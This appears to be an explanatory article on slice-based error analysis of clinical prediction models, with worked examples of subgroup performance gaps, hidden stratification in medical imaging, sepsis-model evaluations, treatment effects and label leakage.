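# Slice-based error analysis of clinical prediction models: finding the patient subgroups where accuracy drops

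## What slice-based error analysis is and the terms it uses

Slice-based error analysis tests a clinical prediction model on separate groups of patients as well as on all of them together. The analyst takes patients whose outcomes are already known, sorts them by simple conditions such as "aged 75 or over", measures the model's errors in each group, and then decides which of the groups where the model performs poorly matter for care. This is useful because a model can score well on a whole population while failing an identifiable group within it. Medical researchers have long done something similar called subgroup analysis, while "slice" is the usual term in machine learning.

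A clinical prediction model is a formula or trained program that gives a patient's probability of a health outcome. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a regression equation that takes eight facts about a patient with breast cancer, including age, tumour size and the number of affected lymph nodes, and returns the probability that the cancer will come back within five years. Many newer models are neural networks or other machine learning programs, but the testing works the same way for all types.

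The test needs a held-out set, which is a group of patients whom the developers kept for testing and did not use to build the model. Results on the patients used to build the model are a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones, because a deep learning model can make almost no errors on its training data and still do badly on new cases (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022, *The medical algorithmic audit*). A held-out set can come from the same population as the training data, or from a different hospital or period to check whether the model still works in a new setting.

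A slice is the set of held-out patients who meet a simple stated condition. The definition follows Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), who in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* build a slice from one or more pairs of a feature and a value (country is Germany, sex is male). They prefer slices with few pairs because people can understand and act on them. A slice's complement is everyone else in the held-out set. In one of their non-medical examples, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 had an average log loss, a penalty that grows as predictions get further from the truth, of 0.35 over 30,000 people. Among the 400 or so with doctorates it was 0.56, but a group that small has little effect on the average.

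### The measures

Several of the examples come from ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 performance measures on ADNEX's predictions for 894 women.

- Event rate: the share of patients in a group who have the outcome.
- Decision threshold: the predicted risk at or above which the clinic acts. For ADNEX a common choice is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one performed on a malignant tumour.
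- Sensitivity: the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, meaning that their predicted risk reaches the threshold.
- Specificity: the share of patients without the outcome whom the model leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value: the share of flagged patients who have the outcome.
- Accuracy: the share of all patients whom the model puts on the correct side of the threshold.
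- Discrimination and AUROC: how well the model ranks patients. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random patient with the outcome scores above a random one without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.
- Calibration: agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs.
- O/E ratio: observed outcomes divided by the number the model expected, which is the sum of its predicted risks. A ratio above 1 means the model underestimated risk. ADNEX had a ratio of 1.23, so there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted.

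A model can have a high AUROC and still be badly calibrated. Dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave the ranking of the women, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold.

Calibration has to be checked by comparing predictions with outcomes over a group of patients, because we can observe whether a patient relapsed but not that patient's probability of relapse. The strictest check would require agreement for every combination of patient characteristics, which Van Calster and colleagues regard as unachievable in practice. Checking named subgroups is a compromise between that ideal and a single figure for all patients.

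### A constructed example: relapse after cancer treatment

The numbers in this example are made up. A model predicts the probability that a patient will relapse within a year of cancer treatment, and a predicted risk of 20% or more triggers closer follow-up. The held-out set has 4,000 patients. The analyst slices them by one condition, whether the patient had been treated for cancer before this treatment.

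| | Never treated before | Treated before | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 3,200 | 800 | 4,000 |
| Relapses | 560 | 240 | 800 |
| Relapses caught | 448 | 132 | 580 |
| Relapses missed | 112 | 108 | 220 |
| False alarms | 528 | 56 | 584 |
| Event rate | 17.5% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| Mean predicted risk | 17.5% | 20.0% | 18.0% |
| O/E ratio | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.11 |
| Accuracy | 80.0% | 79.5% | 79.9% |
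| Sensitivity | 80.0% | 55.0% | 72.5% |
| Specificity | 80.0% | 90.0% | 81.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 45.9% | 70.2% | 49.8% |
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.84 | – |

(The last cell is empty because the AUROC of the whole set also depends on how patients in one group rank against patients in the other, and the two separate figures do not contain that information.)

Among the 3,200 patients never treated before, the model catches 448 relapses and correctly leaves 2,112 patients unflagged, an accuracy of 80.0% (2,560 of 3,200). Among the 800 treated before, it catches 132 relapses and correctly leaves 504 patients unflagged, an accuracy of 79.5% (636 of 800). Comparing accuracy alone would miss that the model catches 80% of relapses in the first group and 55% in the second. Patients treated before make up a fifth of the held-out set but account for 108 of the 220 missed relapses, almost half.

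The arithmetic behind this is short:

accuracy = sensitivity × event rate + specificity × (1 − event rate)

For patients treated before, accuracy is 0.55 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.795. Seven in ten of them do not relapse, so the model's high specificity makes up for its poor sensitivity. Accuracy counts a missed relapse and a false alarm as equally bad, but the clinic's 20% threshold implies that it will accept up to four false alarms for each relapse it catches. Net benefit accounts for this by subtracting a quarter of a true positive for each false alarm. A rule that flagged nobody would classify 3,200 of the 4,000 patients correctly. Its accuracy of 80.0% would be slightly higher than the model's 79.9%, but it would catch no relapses.

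Van Calster and colleagues call a measure improper when a model with the wrong probabilities can be expected to score better on it than a model with the right ones. Accuracy is improper at any threshold other than 50%. In their data, correcting the ADNEX model's risk estimates, which were too low, improved calibration and sensitivity but made accuracy worse.

The O/E ratio suggests that predictions are too low in the weak slice. The model expected 160 relapses among the 800 previously treated patients, and 240 occurred. When predictions are so far below the observed rate, many patients who should get closer follow-up fall below the 20% threshold. AUROC drops only from 0.88 to 0.84, a change that most readers of a validation study would overlook.

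### Hidden stratification in medical images

In the relapse example, the subgroup is easy to identify because the hospital has treatment history on file. Often, nobody has recorded which patients belong to the subgroup that matters. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) call this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look and behave differently. If the test data carry only the broad label, a model can consistently miss one kind without visibly affecting its overall score.

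They described three ways to find such subsets. In schema completion, an expert lists the subtypes in advance and labels the test cases accordingly, so the method can find only the subtypes on the list. In error auditing, a reviewer looks for patterns in the model's mistakes, then labels and measures any subsets found. This takes less labour but depends on the reviewer noticing the pattern, and rare subsets are the most likely to be missed. In algorithmic measurement, a program groups the cases, usually by clustering similar ones, and a person then inspects the clusters with the most errors.

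The researchers began with CIFAR-100, a standard set of 60,000 everyday images in 20 broad classes, each divided into five narrower ones. A network trained only on the broad classes did more than 30 accuracy points worse on some narrow classes than on the broad class they belonged to. When the researchers shuffled the narrow labels, the variance between subclasses dropped by 66% on average, so random variation could not explain most of the original differences. When they removed 75% of the dolphin pictures from the training data, accuracy fell by 4 points on marine mammals as a whole and by 14 points on dolphins.

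Two collections of x-rays showed similar gaps. A model for hip fractures at the Royal Adelaide Hospital, with an AUROC of 0.994, had a sensitivity of 98.1% over 643 fractures but only 90.0% on the subtle ones. There were 38 subtle fractures, so each one changes that figure by more than two points, but the difference was statistically significant. On MURA, a set of bone and joint x-rays labelled normal or abnormal, the AUROC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images containing metal implants and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought the MURA gap unlikely to matter clinically, because degenerative disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding. A large gap in a slice therefore does not by itself show that patients are at risk.

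The chest x-ray result, which worried the researchers much more, concerned pneumothorax, in which air collects around a lung and can collapse it. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an x-ray. The researchers took a publicly available neural network trained on CXR-14, a collection of 112,120 chest x-rays from 30,805 patients, and a radiologist reviewed its errors. Pneumothoraces without a drain were very common among those it missed. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains, and the team measured the network's performance separately on cases with and without one.

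| | All pneumothoraces | With drain | Without drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Sensitivity at 50% specificity | 94% | 99% | 85% |

Four in five pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients who had already been diagnosed and treated. The patients who would benefit from a fast diagnosis were in the other fifth. Positive predictive value was 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without, but it falls whenever an outcome is rarer, so the AUROC is better evidence. An earlier, shorter version of the paper, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), reported the same AUROCs.

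The natural explanation is that the network had partly learned to recognise the drain, though that is probably not the only reason for the errors. Small untreated pneumothoraces are hard to see and radiologists often miss them too, so a model that ignored drains might still do worse on untreated cases. The clustering method gave some independent support for the pattern, with drains in 17% of pneumothoraces in the cluster with many errors and 84% in the cluster with few. The same method found nothing useful on MURA.

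Oakden-Rayner and colleagues mention two other imaging models with gaps of this kind. A head-scan model became substantially worse at finding one type of bleeding when another type was also present, and a chest x-ray triage system did much worse on fractures than on other conditions.

A later study found no such drop. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) tested a commercial chest x-ray program from the Sydney company Annalise.ai on 2,557 x-ray studies, each read by three specialist radiologists. For ordinary pneumothorax, the AUROC was 0.981 over the whole test set and 0.986 among patients without a drain. The developers had trained the program on labels for 124 findings, including drains. The researchers' explanation is that training a program to detect drains as a separate finding makes it less likely to use them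 as a sign of pneumothorax. As circumstantial support, they note that patient position was the only feature they sliced by that was missing from the 124 labels, and that patients who were not upright had the largest fall in AUROC, to 0.968. But air around the lung is also harder to see when a patient is lying down. The study did not include a version of the program trained without the extra labels, so it cannot show whether those labels prevented the drop.

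The study has other limits. It had only 65 ordinary pneumothoraces in the no-drain group to test, and the test images came from the same population as the training images, although 43% of the cases were from a public American collection and the rest from Australian clinics. Annalise.ai paid for the work and employed or hosted nine of the eleven authors; Oakden-Rayner was one of the other two. The researchers treated a difference in AUROC of more than 0.05 as clinically significant, but this threshold can miss large drops in sensitivity. The relapse model's AUROC falls by only 0.04 between its two groups, while its sensitivity falls by 25 points.

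Together, these studies suggest that the failure is common in medical imaging but avoidable. It is much harder to say how common it is among clinical prediction models in general, because few evaluations report the results needed to find out. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a systematic review, recommends reporting discrimination and calibration separately for each patient group. Only one of the studies it covered did this, and none had set a minimum standard for each group in advance.

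Doctors knew of a related problem well before neural networks. Ransohoff and Feinstein described in 1978 how a diagnostic test can perform differently in practice if the original study included too narrow a range of patients. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) uses "spectrum effect" to mean variation in a test's performance between groups of patients.

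### The order of the work

Liu and colleagues make subgroup testing one part of a wider audit that starts from the model's intended use and ends with measures to reduce risk. They treat poor performance in a subgroup as a tentative finding that needs confirming in a large enough sample. Slice-based error analysis does the same. The order of its steps also matters, because an analyst who picks the groups after seeing the results can nearly always find one that looks bad.

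1. Fix the patients, the moment of prediction, the outcome and the decision threshold.
2. Write down which slices to examine, and why, before looking at any results.
3. Measure the model and the outcomes in each slice and in its complement.
4. Work out whether each gap is bigger than chance would produce in a group of that size.
5. Search for weak slices that nobody listed, and measure any that turn up again on patients kept apart from the search.
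6. Look for the cause of each weak slice that holds up, since the cause determines which repair can work.
7. Rank the weak slices by what the errors cost patients, and decide whether to repair the model, restrict its use or leave it as it is.

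## Fixing the patients, the moment of prediction and the outcome

The first step consists of five choices. A poor choice can make the model look weak on a slice where it performs well, or hide a slice where it performs poorly. For the relapse example, the five choices fit in five lines.

| Choice | Relapse example |
|---|---|
| Patients | Everyone who finished cancer treatment at the hospital in the test period |
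| Index time | The day treatment ended |
| Predictions per patient | One |
| Outcome | Relapse, confirmed by scan or biopsy, within 365 days of the index time |
| Model and threshold | The version the clinic will use, with closer follow-up at a predicted risk of 20% or more |

The index time is the moment when the model makes the prediction being tested. The model's inputs and the analyst's slices should use only information already in the hospital's records at that moment. Anything later is either the outcome or care that may have changed the outcome.

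### Who is in the set, and from when

Many hospital studies make predictions at one fixed time per admission. *PORTER* (2026), a paper on prediction models trained on hospital records, sets this time at 23:59 on the day of admission for nearly all its tasks and leaves out admissions in which the patient had already died, gone home or had the outcome. The rule is clear, but it removes patients who deteriorate within hours of arrival, so a slice of emergency admissions would contain only patients who were still in hospital without the outcome at the end of that day.

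Studies that start from known diagnoses often set the index date by counting backwards. *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025) puts it exactly 12 months before the first recorded diagnosis for people with cancer, and 24 months before the last recorded medical condition for people without it. The 24-month gap makes it less likely that someone with an undiagnosed cancer counts as healthy. No clinic could apply these rules to its own patients, because it does not know in advance who will get a diagnosis. *Temporal bias in case-control design* describes how such designs can give too much weight to signs that appear close to the outcome if the study period does not match the information doctors have in practice. The cancer study also required at least five recorded conditions before the index date, so people who rarely see a doctor are missing and no slice can show how the model performs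 on them.

Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, advise against ever including or excluding patients based on data recorded after the first prediction. Their example is a model for heart patients that starts predicting at admission. If the analyst selects patients by their discharge codes, or by a later stay on the cardiology ward, the test set contains people the hospital could not have identified as heart patients on the first day.

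Exclusions can also remove the patients on whom a model does worst. Much of the evidence on this, and on treatment, comes from the Epic sepsis model, which scores hospital patients every 15 or 20 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems sells the model with its medical records software, and hundreds of US hospitals use it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital encounters (emergency visits and admissions) at four US health systems. On the developer's advice, they discarded scores from the first hour if no blood count was available yet, because those scores are unreliable. This excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, who made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare and 30.1% at the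 University of Michigan. A hospital that sliced its sepsis cases by speed of onset would find no usable predictions for this group, and the overall AUROC would not reveal the gap.

### One prediction per patient or many

The relapse model makes one prediction per patient, whereas a sepsis model may make hundreds during a hospital stay. Evaluations of sepsis models usually keep only each patient's highest score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared this with evaluating the predictions as they arrive, using version 2 on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area.

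In the patient-level analysis, the researchers used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for patients without it. In the prediction-level analysis, they went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score of the past two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight.

| | Patient level | Prediction level |
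|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 |

Also muting repeat alerts for eight hours, as many hospitals do, lowered the prediction-level AUROC to 0.53. An early false alert in a patient who later developed sepsis could mute the useful alert that followed.

The patient-level figure overstates the model's performance because the choice of score depends on when sepsis will begin, which nobody knows at the time. The figure does not count false alerts that a septic patient sets off before the eight-hour window. Patients without sepsis also had little time to set off false alerts, since their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

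The drop was smaller in the study by Wong and colleagues, who found an AUROC across four systems of 0.82 to 0.92 at the patient level and 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours of each prediction. Unlike the Boston hospitals, theirs had tuned the model to local data. The hour-by-hour method may also be a harder test, because it compares patients only with others at the same point in their stay.

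The choice of unit matters for slices because lengths of stay differ between groups. In the Boston study, the patient-level AUROC was 0.75 and specificity was 67.8% among patients over 69, compared with 0.87 and 99.2% among patients under 34. Older patients may be harder to score. But if they also stay longer, they collect more scores and have more chances to cross the threshold, which would lower their specificity even if each score were just as good. Tuttle and colleagues compared age groups only at the patient level, so their results cannot separate the two explanations. An analyst should choose the unit that matches the decision, which for an alert system is the individual alert, and use it in every slice.

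### What counts as the outcome

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, and labelled the same patients by three standard definitions. They had trained the model on Sepsis-3, the usual choice in research. SEP-1 is the basis of US hospital quality reporting. The Adult Sepsis Event was designed for public health surveillance and requires a sustained course of antibiotics along with organ dysfunction.

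| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event rate | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Median time from arrival to onset | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| AUROC, all encounters | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| AUROC, admitted directly | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| AUROC, admitted after an operation | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

For the 9,704 patients admitted after an operation, the AUROC is 0.03 to 0.05 lower than for all patients under SEP-1 and Sepsis-3, and 0.25 lower under the Adult Sepsis Event. There are nearly as many cases in this slice under the Adult Sepsis Event as under Sepsis-3 (199 and 210), so a shortage of cases does not explain the difference. Two analysts with the same model and patients could disagree about whether surgical patients are a weak slice because they used different sepsis definitions. The analyst has to choose the definition based on the decision the model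 supports, and before seeing these numbers.

The definition of an outcome also includes when it occurs. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, showed 153 clinicians descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. Most evaluations would count an alert three hours before onset as a success, but these clinicians would typically have begun treatment four hours before the alert.

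How often staff check for an outcome can also differ between slices. Albu and colleagues give the example of delirium, which staff may assess routinely after surgery but only occasionally in other patients. If a model correctly flagged an unassessed patient, this would count as a false alarm, so patients who had no surgery could look like a weak slice because of label errors. Similarly, the Sepsis-3 definition includes only patients who received cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis went unrecognised and untreated is labelled as not having it.

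### Freezing the model and the threshold

If the developer updates the model halfway through the test period, the results for a slice with more patients from the later months partly reflect a different model. Dutta and colleagues kept the version, training settings and calibration unchanged throughout and ran the model silently, so its scores could not influence care.

The threshold should be fixed too. Wong and colleagues set a separate threshold at each health system, ranging from 14 to 37, so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases there. This is a reasonable way to compare hospitals, but it makes sensitivity equal by design, so the differences appear in other measures such as specificity, which ranged from 83% to 96%. Doing the same for slices would hide the main finding of the relapse example. An analyst could lower the threshold for previously treated patients until the model caught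 80% of their relapses, and the analysis would show no gap in sensitivity even though the clinic still used 20%. A separate threshold for one group may be a good remedy, but the first measurement should use the threshold that the clinic will use.

### Treatment before the index time

Treatment is the hardest part of this step because its effect on the analysis depends on when it happens. Treatment that ended before the index time is an ordinary fact about the patient. In the relapse example, "treated for cancer before this treatment" is a valid slice if the hospital had that history on file by the day of the prediction.

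Patients can be sliced by treatment history even if the model does not use it as an input. Neher and Wolfson (2026) point out in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* that the variables used to check a model can be entirely different from its inputs. This slice is worth checking when a model leaves out earlier treatment, because the model has no direct way to adjust for it.

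### Treatment around the index time

Treatment that begins close to the index time shows that a doctor already suspects the disease. A model can then score well by detecting that suspicion, without telling the doctor anything new.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in version 1 of the Epic sepsis model, using 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. The researchers counted orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate (a blood test for suspected sepsis) as signs that a clinician had recognised possible sepsis. In 84.8% of cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The researchers then scored the model three times, each time with a stricter limit on which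 predictions counted.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before sepsis criteria and before any sign of clinical recognition | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. The 0.62 is close to what other hospitals found. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for version 1 over 922,754 patients, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

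Some of the fall in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47 happened because less information is available early in a stay. The median number of laboratory and medication orders on file was 22 at the first sign of recognition, against 79 when patients met the criteria. To judge how much this mattered, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUROC fell further, which fits the idea that it relied on the orders, and antibiotics were one of its inputs. The study covers a single hospital, and an order for a blood test is only a proxy for what a doctor was thinking.

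Slice comparisons can mislead when doctors recognise disease earlier in some groups than in others. If staff on one ward order cultures promptly and staff on another wait, more of the predictions on the first ward will come after recognition, and the model could look better there without helping anyone. Repeating each slice's measurements using only predictions made before the first sign of clinical recognition corrects for this.

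Version 2 does much better on this test. When Wong and colleagues moved the event time to the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a body culture, the AUROC fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90 across the four systems. Version 1, scored up to the onset of sepsis in the same study, reached 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2 still produces many false alarms, with a positive predictive value of 13% to 26% at a sensitivity of 60%.

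One weakness of the study is that the alerts were live, so they could prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics. These orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so an alert could help create the outcome it predicted. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the hospitals switched versions, but all the hospitals had used version 1 alerts before. The silent test by Dutta and colleagues avoids this problem. Its AUROC of 0.89 for Sepsis-3 did not fall when they counted only predictions made before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order. Precision rose in the lactate analysis, which suggests that the mix of patients also changed, so the two AUROCs are hard to compare directly.

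### Treatment after the index time

Treatment that starts after the prediction can prevent the outcome. For example, a model may correctly predict a 30% risk without treatment for a slice of 1,000 patients, half of whom then get a drug that halves the risk.

- Untreated half: 500 × 0.30 = 150 outcomes
- Treated half: 500 × 0.15 = 75 outcomes
- Observed event rate: 225 ÷ 1,000 = 22.5%
- O/E ratio: 225 ÷ 300 = 0.75

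The model appears to overpredict, although every prediction was right. If nobody in the complement gets the drug, the complement's O/E ratio is 1.00 and the drug causes the whole gap between the two groups.

The same mechanism can hide a real error. A model that predicted 22.5% for this slice would have an O/E ratio of 1.00 while underestimating the untreated risk by a quarter. *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (2022) makes this point about comparisons between patient groups. The distortion is larger in groups where treatment is more common or more effective, so a standard comparison can make a model look fair when it disadvantages one group.

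Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017), in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, simulated the problem with a correct model and a drug that was given to half the patients and halved their odds of the outcome. When treatment was random, the O/E ratio was 0.79 and AUROC barely changed. When higher-risk patients were more likely to be treated, the O/E ratio was 0.76 and AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.63.

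Whether to correct for this depends on what the clinic uses the model for. If the model predicts risk under usual care, and future patients will get the same care, then 0.75 is a real overestimate. If the clinic uses the model to decide who should get the drug, the analyst has to evaluate it against the outcome expected without the drug. Statisticians call this counterfactual evaluation. In the relapse example, some of the 800 previously treated patients might have received a preventive drug after the index time. If so, there would have been more than 240 relapses without the drug, and the model's underestimate would be worse than the O/E ratio of 1.50 suggests.

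#### Estimating the outcome without treatment

The simplest approach is to drop the treated patients, which works if treatment was random. But doctors usually treat the patients they are most worried about, so the remaining patients are healthier than the slice as a whole. Suppose a slice has 500 patients with a 10% risk and 500 with a 50% risk, for an average of 30%. If doctors treat 20% of the low-risk group and 80% of the high-risk group, the untreated patients have an average risk of only 18%.

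| | Low risk | High risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Left untreated | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Outcomes among the untreated | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Weight per untreated patient | 1.25 | 5 | – |
| Weighted outcomes | 50 | 250 | 300 |

Among the untreated patients the event rate is 90 ÷ 500, or 18%, below the true 30%. Inverse probability weighting corrects this by counting each untreated patient 1 ÷ (probability of staying untreated) times. High-risk patients had a 20% chance of staying untreated, so each untreated one counts as five. The weighted total is 300 outcomes in 1,000 patients, which matches the true 30%.

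Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, describe this method for error measures, AUROC and calibration. They also describe an alternative, which models the expected prediction error among untreated patients with given characteristics and then averages it over all patients. A doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches and gives the right answer in large samples if either the model of treatment or the model of the errors is correct. None of these methods requires the prediction model under test to be correct. Neher and Wolfson apply the same idea within subgroups, measuring the average difference between the estimated untreated outcome and the predicted risk, as part of a tree method that searches for weak slices.

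All these methods depend on assumptions that the data cannot fully confirm:

- Consistency: the outcome recorded for an untreated patient is the one that "no treatment" would have produced, and "no treatment" means the same thing for everyone. Hospital records can break this when they lump different treatments together or miss some of them.
- Exchangeability: among patients with the same recorded characteristics, treated and untreated patients would have had the same risk without treatment. This fails if doctors acted on something important that nobody recorded. The recorded characteristics can include facts that the prediction model does not use.
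- Positivity: every kind of patient had some chance of staying untreated. This can hold in the held-out set as a whole and fail in one slice, for instance if a guideline requires treatment for everyone over 75.

Pajouheshnia and colleagues simulated what happens when these assumptions fail. The true O/E ratio was 1.00, but when an unrecorded factor influenced both treatment and outcome, the weighted estimate fell to 0.87, 0.67 and 0.38 as the factor's effect on the outcome grew. In the two worst cases, ignoring treatment gave an estimate closer to the true value. When doctors treated 95% of patients above a fixed risk, the weighted AUROC averaged 0.57 instead of 0.67 and varied widely between runs.

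Weighting also makes the results depend more heavily on a small number of patients. In the table above, 100 untreated patients carry half the total weight, and a slice of 100 patients might include only ten who were untreated.

Even so, the correction is usually worth trying when treatment dates are available. *Prediction under interventions* (2023) extends it to data that follow patients over time. In its simulations, analyzing only never-treated patients made a correct model look miscalibrated, while the counterfactual method gave O/E ratios very close to 1. When the researchers violated the method's assumptions, its estimates were still less biased than those from the subset analysis in 58 of 64 comparisons.

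Published studies often omit treatment dates. *Treatment use in prognostic model research*, a review of cardiovascular studies, found that reports rarely cover all the relevant treatments and hardly ever mention changes in treatment. An analyst who cannot make the correction should at least report, next to the O/E ratio, the share of patients in each slice and in its complement who started treatment after the index time.

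### Slice variables recorded too late

The last check before slicing is whether the hospital had each slice variable on file at the index time. Discharge diagnoses fail this check most often. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained models to predict death in hospital from billing diagnosis codes alone, using 422,534 admissions in MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.976, and its strongest predictors included the codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. Coders finalise these codes after discharge, so they were not available at the time of the prediction. Of 92 published studies that predicted an outcome within the same admission from MIMIC data, 37 used such codes as inputs.

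Slicing on information recorded after the prediction causes a similar problem, because the outcome can affect who is in the slice. Suppose the analyst of the relapse model sliced by "had an unscheduled scan within three months of treatment". Symptoms of relapse are a common reason for such a scan. If 400 patients had one and 200 of them relapsed, a mean predicted risk of 20% would give an O/E ratio of 2.5. The model would appear to fail severely on this slice, but nobody could have identified those patients on the day of the prediction.

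Some late entries describe things that were already true at the index time. A laboratory may report a tumour's subtype two weeks after the prediction, although the subtype has not changed. Slicing by subtype can show where the errors occur, as the radiologists' labels for subtle fractures did, but the clinic cannot use the subtype to handle those patients differently at the time of prediction.

The analyst lists the time at which the record system stored each slice variable and compares it with the index time. Ramadan and colleagues recommend storage time because other timestamps can mislead. Even the flag that marks a diagnosis as "present on admission" is unsafe, since coders add it after assigning the codes. Albu and colleagues advise also extracting the clinical time and using it to date the outcome. For example, if a blood sample shows kidney injury, the injury is dated to when the nurse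 drew the sample, even if the result arrived hours later. For long-term conditions such as diabetes, codes from earlier admissions are usually a safe substitute, as long as nobody has edited them since.

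## Choosing slices in advance

Prespecified slices are those the analyst lists before seeing any results. Each slice needs a condition that the hospital can look up on the day of the prediction and a reason to expect the model to do worse on that slice. Every extra slice raises the odds that the model looks weak on one by chance, so a slice without a reason should come off the list.

Most good reasons fall under one of five headings:

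- Different disease mechanism: the same inputs imply a different risk because the biology differs. A cancer that has already survived one treatment may resist the next.
- Different care: doctors treat or monitor the group differently, which changes the outcome or the chance that anyone records it.
- Different measurement: another scanner, laboratory or coding habit produces the model's inputs.
- Few patients in the training data: the model had little chance to learn the group's pattern.
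- A history of worse care: late diagnosis or poor access has shaped the group's records.

Writing down the reason for choosing a slice also lets analysts predict the direction of the error. If earlier treatment makes a cancer harder to cure, the observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio should be above 1. If a hospital scans some patients less often after treatment, it will record fewer of their relapses, and the ratio could fall below 1 even though the model was right.

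### Asking people who know the patients

When researchers choose patient groups without guidance, they mostly test demographic ones. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI from 2020 to 2024 and counted the variables that defined the groups.

| Type of variable | Studies using it | Most common examples |
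|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 66 (90%) | Sex (49), race or ethnicity (47), age (26) |
| Socioeconomic | 14 (19%) | Insurance (6), income (5), education (5) |
| Clinical | 10 (14%) | Disease status (3) |
| System or institution | 4 (5%) | Hospital location (2), type of scanner (1) |

The researchers kept only studies of fairness between groups, and their search terms included "bias mitigation", so the 90% partly reflects what people mean by fairness. Ordinary validation studies may slice by clinical variables more often. Still, none of the 73 studies sliced by disability or limited English. The paper also cites a test of an FDA-cleared breast cancer screening system that performed evenly across race, ethnicity and age but did worse on some types of image and tumour.

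The same researchers interviewed 28 patients, clinicians and developers at Stanford Health Care about three prediction tools. They interviewed 20 people individually and eight patients in two focus groups. Among other questions, they asked whether any groups of patients or clinicians were more likely than others to be harmed, and "Do you have any concerns about how this model was trained?" They identified 11 groups from the answers.

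| Tool | What it predicts | Groups that people named |
|---|---|---|
| LabAlert | Whether the next laboratory result will be stable, so that doctors can skip the test | Patients on blood thinners; with low platelet counts; on chemotherapy; on dialysis; by length of stay; with conditions such as cancer, heart disease or sepsis |
| HeartRead | Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, from a heart tracing | Young Black athletes |
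| SendOff | Readmission within 30 days of discharge | Patients with limited English; with low income or unstable housing; from outside Stanford; with mental illness, diabetes, weak immunity or frailty |

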